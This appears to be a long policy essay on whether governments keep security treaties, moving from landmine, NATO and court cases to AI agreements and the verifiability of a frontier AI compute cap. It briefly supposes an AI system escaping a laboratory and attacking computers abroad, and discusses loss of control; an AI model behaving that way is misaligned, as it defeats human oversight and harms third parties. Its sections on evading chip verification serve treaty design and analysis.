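Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so all five had left by late February 2026. They had complied until then. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines, and none of the five appears to have secretly rebuilt its stocks before leaving.

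The case supports the view that states won't keep a promise at the expense of their security, but it isn't an example of a breach. These governments could easily leave the treaty, and they had little reason to hide what they were doing, because a border minefield deters an invasion best when the enemy knows about it. Public attention didn't stop them, perhaps because voters near Russia were more worried about an invasion than about the mines.

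Ukraine, by contrast, can't complete its withdrawal while it is at war, because the treaty delays withdrawal until the war ends. So in July 2025 its government told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this.

### NATO's spending pledge

Higher stakes can also make governments more likely to keep an agreement. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO members that spent less than 2 percent of their national output on defence promised to aim to move towards that level within ten years. Three members met the target in 2014, and about six did in 2021. The number rose quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in August 2025 NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would meet the target that year. Members had already set a new target in June 2025 of 5 percent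 by 2035, including 3.5 percent for core military spending.

The pledge was political, not legal, and worded so loosely that a member could increase its spending slowly and still claim to have complied. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of fear of Russia and American complaints about free riding. The countries nearest to Russia, such as Poland and the Baltic states, generally raised spending first, which suggests that the threat mattered more than the promise. The pledge may still have helped defence ministers win arguments over budgets, since it gave them a number their government had already accepted.

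The spending pledge is evidence against the middle version of the claim, that compliance falls as the stakes rise. The stakes rose sharply after 2014 and again after 2022, and compliance rose too, because the pledge required members to do what the danger already gave them a reason to do. Danger gave the Baltic states a reason to keep the pledge and a reason to leave the landmine ban in the same year.

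### Great powers and international courts

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in July 2016 that no permanent member of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France) had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. His article in *The Diplomat*, *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict*, appeared just before a tribunal was due to rule on China's claims in the South China Sea.

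The words "in its own view" make the argument circular again, so a fair test has to establish the stakes from other evidence first.

The South China Sea case passes that test. China's leaders had described their territorial claims there as vital long before the Philippines began the case in 2013. China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights. China called the award null and void and kept its artificial islands. For a while it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, a reef where the tribunal had criticised it for keeping them out, but this followed a change of president in Manila. Mazarr and colleagues observe that many of China's actions on its regional claims skirt formal international law without directly violating it, but China rejected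 the award much more openly.

*Nicaragua v. United States* also fits. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the World Court for arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the Reagan administration had tried to exempt disputes with Central American countries from its acceptance of the court's authority. The court held that the exemption couldn't take effect so quickly because the United States had promised six months' notice. The United States then stopped taking part in the case and withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law. Congress approved $100 million for the rebels that year, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the ruling.

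The United States did change its conduct in one respect, stopping the mining in 1984 after an outcry in Congress and before the court had decided whether it could hear the case. Domestic politics and public attention seem to have influenced this more than the court did.

The Chagos Islands dispute is the best candidate for a counterexample. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before granting it independence, and removed their inhabitants to make way for an American military base on Diego Garcia. In 2015 a tribunal found that Britain had acted unlawfully when it declared a marine protected area around them. In 2019 the World Court advised, by 13 votes to one, that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain rejected the opinion, which wasn't binding. But it opened talks in 2022, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty to give the islands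 to Mauritius and lease back Diego Garcia for 99 years.

Britain was therefore willing to give up sovereignty after losing in court, which we would not expect from Allison's claim. But it kept the military base, and its ministers argued that a secure lease would protect the base better than a disputed title. The transfer was still incomplete in January 2026, when President Trump called the deal an act of great stupidity. The case is some evidence that a ruling can change what a great power sees as its security interest, but much weaker evidence that a ruling can override that interest.

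Small countries also reject rulings they dislike. Dutton's *Testing the Boundaries* reviews nine disputes over seas and islands that went to courts or arbitrators. Governments wholly or partly failed to carry out three of the decisions, in disputes between Eritrea and Yemen, Colombia and Nicaragua, and Croatia and Slovenia. None of these governments suffered significant political consequences. Colombia rejected the World Court's ruling after public outrage at home, then lawfully left the treaty that had brought it before the court. Croatia refused to accept the arbitrators' decision because Slovenia had tampered with the tribunal.

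The United States accepted a 1984 ruling that divided the Gulf of Maine between it and Canada, despite protests from its fishing industry, and enforced the boundary within two weeks. Peru gained about 50,000 square kilometres of sea from Chile in 2014, although Chile kept the richest fishing grounds near the shore. Dutton finds that states accept rulings more readily when they have agreed in advance to be bound and when the outcome isn't too surprising. These factors would apply to great powers too. China did not agree to the South China Sea case or its terms, so Allison's examples partly reflect how the cases reached the courts.

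### What separates the kept agreements from the broken ones

The main agreements on weapons and defence differ in several ways that could explain their fate:

| Agreement | Means of checking | What a cheater could gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A secret arsenal of doubtful use | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| INF Treaty | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and spies | A class of missile its rival lacked | Kept at first; Russia later cheated |
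| Iran's nuclear deal | Continuous inspection of enrichment | A quicker route to a bomb | Kept until after the United States left |
| New START | Inspections until 2020 | A few hundred more warheads | Limits roughly kept; inspections refused |
| Landmine ban | Members' own reports | Stronger border defences | Five members left lawfully |
| NATO's spending pledge | Published budgets | Savings at the allies' expense | Late, then met |

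Verification best distinguishes the treaties that states kept from those they broke. Both secret breaches happened where inspectors had never gone or had left. But verification may partly be a result of good relations. Governments that intend to comply are more willing to admit inspectors, and Russia shut them out when its relations with the United States collapsed. Detecting a breach also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as the long American delay in responding to the INF Treaty breach showed.

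Breakout explains fewer of these outcomes than the theory might suggest, though North Korea is the important exception. Neither the Soviet germ programme nor the Russian missile produced a decisive advantage. The prospect of breakout probably matters more before governments sign a treaty, because it makes them refuse or demand terms like those that slowed Iran's route to a bomb.

How long an agreement lasts seems to depend most on shared interest. Iran and the United States had opposed interests but found a bargain both preferred to no deal, and it lasted until a new American president judged it differently. The naval treaties between the wars ended similarly. Inspection can show each side that the other is complying, but it can't ensure that both still want the agreement.

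The Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty both allowed withdrawal at a few months' notice, but Moscow cheated on both instead of withdrawing. Withdrawal would have warned its rivals and released them from the same limits. A government is more likely to withdraw when it gains nothing from secrecy, as with Poland and its minefields.

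## What governments have signed, and left out, on AI

Governments have promised so little about artificial intelligence (AI) that they have almost nothing to break or withdraw from. They have negotiated one general treaty on it, which was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, and several non-binding declarations. These texts are still useful evidence of how stakes affect agreements, because governments choose what to leave out as well as what to put in.

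### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation of 46 countries behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing their risks and offering a remedy to people whose rights an AI system has violated. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union, according to Eunews (2024). China and Russia did not sign.

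Article 3 of the convention limits what it covers in four ways:

- National defence is entirely outside it.
- A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these should still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- It does not apply to research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
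- A state must address the risks that private companies create, but it can either apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures".

Suppose a government uses face recognition to catch people who claim welfare benefits twice, and uses the same software to follow suspected spies. The convention would cover the first use. The government could exempt the second by calling it a matter of national security, and in practice it would usually decide whether that was so. If its army used the software to choose targets, the convention would not apply.

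The limit on research probably matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company could train such a system and run many of its tests before the convention applied. The rule on companies also gives governments wide discretion. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for private entities, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

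The AI convention's exclusion of defence is weak evidence that governments wanted to protect their AI weapons. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its work, so its members would probably have left defence out of a convention on any subject. The statute did not require them to exempt national security as well. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights for security reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights can rule that they have gone too far, as it did in 2021 over Britain's mass interception of communications. European governments are still bound by that convention when they use AI, so the security exemption matters less for them than for signatories outside the court's jurisdiction, such as the United States and Japan.

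The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, and a month later Albania became the 21st signatory, according to the Council of Europe. No one else had ratified it by then. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needed at least four more ratifications, including at least three from members. A signature alone doesn't oblige a state to carry out a treaty, so the United States and most of the other signatories had not yet accepted any of the convention's main duties.

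### Summit declarations and the United Nations

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The governments accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research into the risks. The declaration doesn't oblige any government to test, limit or report anything, so it would be hard to break.

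The next large summit to divide the major powers was in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement did not deal well enough with national security. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed another voluntary declaration.

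In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments. The other is a panel of 40 scientists that summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but cannot recommend policy. Despite these limits, the United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. Paraguay cast the only other vote against.

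### Promises about military AI

Governments have addressed weapons in at least one text on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. This high-stakes commitment is the clearest the two countries have made on AI.

The agreement between the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons probably has little depth, however. The United States had already said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that a human would remain involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have given up more, but there is no public evidence that it planned to let a machine decide. The two governments also did not define human control, so a president with six minutes to respond to an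 AI system's warning, and no other information, would still formally be making the decision.

The strongest military powers tend not to endorse texts that cover military AI more broadly. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use. The United States and China did not, even though it wasn't binding.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

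Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but apparently held no second round before Biden left office.

The talks resumed under President Donald Trump as part of economic diplomacy. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said the two countries had held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng have led this work.

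Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published a list of what the two leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. The governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference was the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and said that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue" and places it seventh of eight items.

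Neither government defined an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published agreement does not include that threshold. If an AI system belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might therefore expect a call while Washington treated the matter as an ordinary crime.

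The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

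### What November produced

On 10 November, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the United States and China had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. At about the same time, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said they were still setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

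Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no agreement on AI. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

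Bessent went further in a television interview that day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how it would work or who would monitor it. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue in November.

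Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, also quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. If a general ordered an attack and a thousand drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the second version but break the first.

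Governments give up almost nothing by agreeing to the second version, because none wants software to start a war by itself. The first could put them at a military disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies. Requiring a human to approve each decision slows the army down. The United States has similar ambitions. In September its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a news report on the Shenzhen understanding.

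### How important each government says AI is

Any future test of the core-interest view should establish the stakes before looking at compliance, to avoid circularity. Both governments have already left plenty of evidence of the stakes in AI.

American officials describe AI as a race the United States has to win. In the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". After the Shenzhen meeting he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said on the same day that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding was unrelated to this competition. Trump has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although in November he said he was open to reasonable rules if they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

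American export controls are stronger evidence than these speeches, because they cost American companies sales. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including access through rented computing power in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese companies can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but added that China would then make its own. Washington seems willing to give up only a little of its lead for money.

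Chinese leaders talk more about risk. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts his measured tone in September with Trump's dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity. But China also treats AI as a source of growth. In August 2025 its government set a target for more than 70 percent of the country to use AI devices and agents by 2027. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer AI text and image generators to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

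Weiss and Wallace would therefore probably rate AI as highly central for Beijing, since it affects economic growth, national security and the party's control of information. Xi's support for international rules does not show that the stakes are lower for China, because a country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the leader, and the leader has more reason to refuse them. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If China caught up, the two governments might well switch positions on such rules.

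Public attention seems to be pushing the American government toward limits on AI. According to WGCU, Trump announced the guardrails after technology outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and after midterm voters in both parties opposed the unrestricted building of data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Trump may have promised guardrails without saying what they were because he faced this public pressure while American officials were citing the stakes as a reason to avoid limits. There is much less sign of public pressure for limits in China, where the government controls the press.

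### Do governments leave out the hardest matters when they draft?

The main texts suggest that they often do:

| Text | What governments accepted | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | AI could cause catastrophic harm; cooperation on research | Any duty to limit or test AI |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | AI should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Defence; national security if a state chooses; most research before release |
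| US-China statement, 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses; a definition of human control |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Scientific reports and annual talks | Military AI |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Talks and an incident channel | A definition of an incident; any limit on AI |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | A written text |

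Suppose a government runs 100 AI systems and would break a treaty's rules with five of them, all military. Its compliance rate would be 95 percent under a treaty that covered every system and 100 percent under one that left out military systems, even though it would run all 100 exactly the same way. This is a version of the selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe, except that here governments narrow the rules instead of declining to sign.

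Governments sometimes leave a subject out of a treaty for reasons other than an intention to misbehave. The Council of Europe would probably have excluded defence anyway, and United Nations members have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva since 2014. A narrow treaty can also be better than none, since Japan or the United States might never have signed a convention that covered their own intelligence agencies.

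The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding both deal with war, so governments have not simply left high-stakes matters out. In the nuclear statement, the two governments seem to have promised only what they already intended to do, and the Shenzhen understanding exists only in one official's description. Either approach can make a commitment easy to keep, even on a high-stakes subject. The commitments on civilian AI aren't demanding either, which suggests that governments are wary of limits on AI in general, not only on its military uses.

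### No state has faced a real test

A good record of compliance on AI would so far mean very little, because no government seems to have wanted to do something it had promised not to do. The convention wasn't in force by the summer of 2026, and the summit declarations forbid nothing. No government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear attack, though it would be hard to find out if one did.

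The closest thing to a failure is the agreement between Biden and Xi to hold talks on AI, after which their officials met once. The exchange due by November 2026 may have taken place quietly at the technical level that Rubio described, but if so, the public cannot tell what it achieved.

The incident channel could be the first real test, because a warning might hurt the government that sends it. Suppose an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts attacking computers abroad. A warning from Beijing would help the Americans defend themselves, but it would also reveal how capable the system was and that the laboratory had lost control of it. A government that fears embarrassment may wait, as China did when it hid the danger of SARS. An American government that has just told voters it leads the world in AI would also have reason to delay.

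Governments also sometimes stop using communication channels when relations are worst. In February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call.

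## Would a frontier AI treaty be kept?

No government has signed a treaty that limits frontier AI, so any forecast has to start from proposals, most of them written by researchers who favour a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls for a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Public AI safety institutes, which several governments have created since 2023, would set that threshold and audit the models during development. If an institute found a model's risks unacceptable, the government concerned would have to halt the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

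In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO agree on a simpler rule, a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. They would raise the cap in steps as the risks became easier to manage. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for raising it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

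Neither treaty is likely soon. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026 that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. Any forecast of compliance therefore has to assume that the United States and China have signed one. By then both governments would probably think AI more dangerous than they do today, since otherwise they would not have signed. Their present attitudes are therefore a better guide to whether they will sign than to whether they would comply.

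### The obligations, ranked by stakes

The table ranks the main obligations from the lowest stakes for governments to the highest, regardless of public attention. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and American officials expect the two countries to share test methods. Finke assumes the cap on training, and Scholefield and colleagues propose the other obligations. The order and forecasts are judgements based on how states have treated earlier agreements.

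| Obligation | What a government would gain by cheating | How soon others would notice | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share methods of testing models | Keeps a few technical secrets | Perhaps never | Kept, because it requires little |
| Warn others of serious incidents | Avoids embarrassment; hides what a system can do | Days if the damage crosses a border; perhaps never if it doesn't | Often late or incomplete |
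| Make cloud companies report large users of computing power | Shields favoured companies and military customers | Months, from trade and financial records | Mostly kept, with gaps where regulators are weak |
| Let outsiders audit models, and stop dangerous ones | An earlier release | Weeks, if auditors see the real model | Audits accepted; orders to stop resisted |
| Cap the computing power used in training | A more capable model, perhaps a lasting lead | Before training starts at a large new site; perhaps never at a small hidden one | Kept if both sides fear the danger and can find hidden chips; otherwise the likeliest to fail |
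| Admit inspectors to data centres | Protects military and commercial secrets; hides a breach of the cap | At once, if the government refuses | Refused openly when relations worsen |

Cheating wouldn't necessarily increase steadily down the table. A government that failed to report an embarrassing incident would risk little, and others might never find out. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its whale catches for decades. Shutting out inspectors would break a much more important rule, but everyone would know the same day.

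Some breaches would come from companies. A developer could avoid a reporting rule by dividing one training run among several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer into smaller ones to stay under a reporting limit. A government could miss this without wanting to break the treaty, which is the kind of failure the managerial school expects.

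The rule on dangerous models would be hard to apply even in good faith. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe. Honest experts could therefore disagree about whether a model's risks were unacceptable, and the model's home government would be tempted to take the more lenient view. Governments would probably let auditors in more readily than they would stop a model worth billions of dollars, just as governments that lose human rights cases pay compensation more readily than they prosecute their own officers.

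Trager proposes an international body to set standards for AI, modelled on the boards that oversee global finance. It would probably deal mostly with the upper half of the table, where agreement is easier and a breach would do less harm.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

A cap on training is the most ambitious of these obligations, and its supporters have done the most work on how to check compliance. Several of them work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt superintelligence development, or the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the danger of human extinction, so their estimates of what is feasible may be somewhat optimistic. They are, however, frank about the gaps.

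Most plans for checking compliance begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. They would also need access to China's chip factories.

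Inspectors could start counting existing chips almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they do this by visiting data centres, where they would also install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Later, chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. However, a government that extracted a chip's secret digital key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

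Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of that work on computers both sides trust. They would then add up the computing time they couldn't account for.

Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, and inspectors confirmed the records for 95 percent of that time. The unconfirmed time comes to 15,000 chip-days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training, so the unconfirmed time would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is far below a cap of 10²⁵ operations. But 20 data centres with the same gap could reach the cap together if they shared a training run, and developers are getting better at sharing runs between sites.

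Inspectors could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips whose outside connections are fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the groups to train a large model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's network traffic so that inspectors could check it later. The design is only schematic, and the device would not reveal undeclared chips.

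Another plan would limit the means of cheating. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, factories stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The millions of training chips that already exist would still need to be monitored.

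### Finding chips that a government has hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first on hidden chips. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Many of the untraced chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

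Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 10,000 H100s. They may miss smaller ones. With the same assumptions as before, a hidden site of that size could reach various caps in the following times:

| Cap on one training run (operations) | Time needed at a hidden site |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month |
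| 10²⁶ | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years |

Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, so a small hidden site could exceed any of them within about a month. A looser cap would be much easier to enforce but would restrain less. A stricter treaty would therefore increase the temptation to cheat and make cheating easier to hide.

The danger depends on what the cheater could build. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is, by outside estimates, about half of what GPT-4 needed in 2023, so by itself it would not put a country ahead today. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a cap that is safe this year may be too loose in a few years.

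A large new site would be easier to detect. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site would take a year. Satellites could detect construction long before any training began, so the other side would have time to respond.

Small research projects are nearly impossible to find. About half of the new methods used in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models were developed with fewer than eight H100 chips, according to research cited in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher doesn't know of any method that could find all clusters this small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test them.

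Scher lists 28 possible checks on research, including interviews, software that reviews a company's code, and rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also estimates that a legal ban would cut frontier AI work to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative.

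Governments have used some of these checks in other fields. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a sudden inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. Scher and Thiergart think most of their technical methods need years of development, though physical access could often substitute for them. No government seems to have tried any of these methods on a rival's AI chips.

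### Why sceptics expect cheating

Chris McGuire and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued against an AI treaty before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the White House under Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He and R Street favour talks but expect China to break any binding limits.

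McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that AI is a core interest for Beijing, which mainly fears falling further behind the United States. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He thinks China mainly wants such talks as a way to get American technology. There is strong evidence that AI is a core interest for both governments. But enriching uranium was a core interest for Iran, and its nuclear deal still restrained it for more than three years.

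McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, but he gives no example of one that it broke. His evidence is mostly about China's reluctance to negotiate, such as Chinese military strategists' argument that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union. That reluctance isn't evidence that China would break a treaty it had signed. A government that stays out of treaties it dislikes, as China did with the landmine ban, may be more likely than others to keep the ones it joins. China's failure to stop its companies from exporting missile technology to Iran is better evidence for McGuire's view, though it may reflect Beijing's limited control over companies more than its intentions.

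The sceptics have a stronger case on verification. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, which governments could use to limit battleships, and that inspectors couldn't tell a lawful research programme from an unlawful one. This is largely true of small research projects but too strong for large training runs, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

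McGuire calls any agreement "impossible to verify", but his own plan assumes otherwise. He wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects China would then be far more likely to comply, for fear that the United States would use its better AI to detect cheating. If American AI could do that, at least one side could verify the agreement. His real objection seems to be to an agreement between near equals.

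R Street concludes that a treaty would bind only honest states, and gives two examples. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system and built the ships it wanted, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

Neither example shows that the other parties lost much by complying. The United States didn't build its navy up to the treaty limits for much of the period, so its reluctance to spend held it back more than the treaty did. The United States had also renounced biological weapons before it signed the convention, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage.

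The argument is stronger for AI, because a government that kept to a cap would give up something it badly wanted. If one country stopped training larger models while the other secretly continued for two years, the first would lose two years of progress and might not know it. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it is a better argument against an AI treaty without inspections than against one with them.

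### Why supporters expect compliance

Supporters reply that a government might comply out of fear for itself. If a more capable AI system could escape human control, it would also threaten the country that built it, so a government wouldn't gain from secretly building one.

The earlier example of two states that limit a weapon can include this danger. A state got 5 by cheating while the other complied, and 3 when both complied. Suppose cheating also carries a chance p that the state loses control of its AI, an outcome worth −10. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − p) − 10p on average, or 5 − 15p, which is less than 3 if p is more than about 13 percent. A government that believed the chance was 20 percent wouldn't cheat even if nobody could catch it, but one that believed it was 5 percent would still be tempted.

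Verification would matter even to a government that feared frontier AI. If it suspected its rival was already cheating, it might decide to catch up, because it would face much of the danger even if it kept the treaty. Good inspections could reassure it that the rival was holding back.

Governments also have to believe that the danger comes from their own AI, not only from their rival's. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes an example of the opposite belief from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He wants to slow development but thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes AI can be built safely. A president who agreed with him could consider AI very dangerous and still want to keep building it.

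Trump seems less worried. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to VOA. Nothing in that remark or in Xi's call for human control of AI suggests that either leader thinks his own country's AI companies might cause a catastrophe.

Finke finds some hope in the history of nuclear arms control. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that such fears persuaded governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as a threat to their sovereignty. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most reason to fear a nuclear war, did not open their missile bases and factories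 to each other's inspectors until the INF Treaty of 1987. Fear helped them agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year of the crisis, but that treaty didn't need inspectors because they could detect the tests it banned from a distance.

Supporters also expect inspections to expose cheating sooner, which would make it less attractive. This is plausible for large data centres. But catching a cheater only helps if the other states can respond, and Finke assumes that they would have little power to do so. He thinks that unless the great powers had some technical means of shutting down each other's data centres, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation seems a weak restraint, since the survey experiments on broken treaties suggest that a breach in one field does limited harm to trust in others.

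Finke's plan would let members leave on four months' notice, because a country that had not signed might be able to buy enough chips to catch up and build a data centre in about that time. A government worried about this could then leave lawfully instead of cheating. But an exit clause doesn't help when a government gains from secrecy, as Moscow did under the INF Treaty. A secret lead in AI could be very valuable, so the clause might help most with governments that have lost faith in the treaty but don't plan to get ahead.

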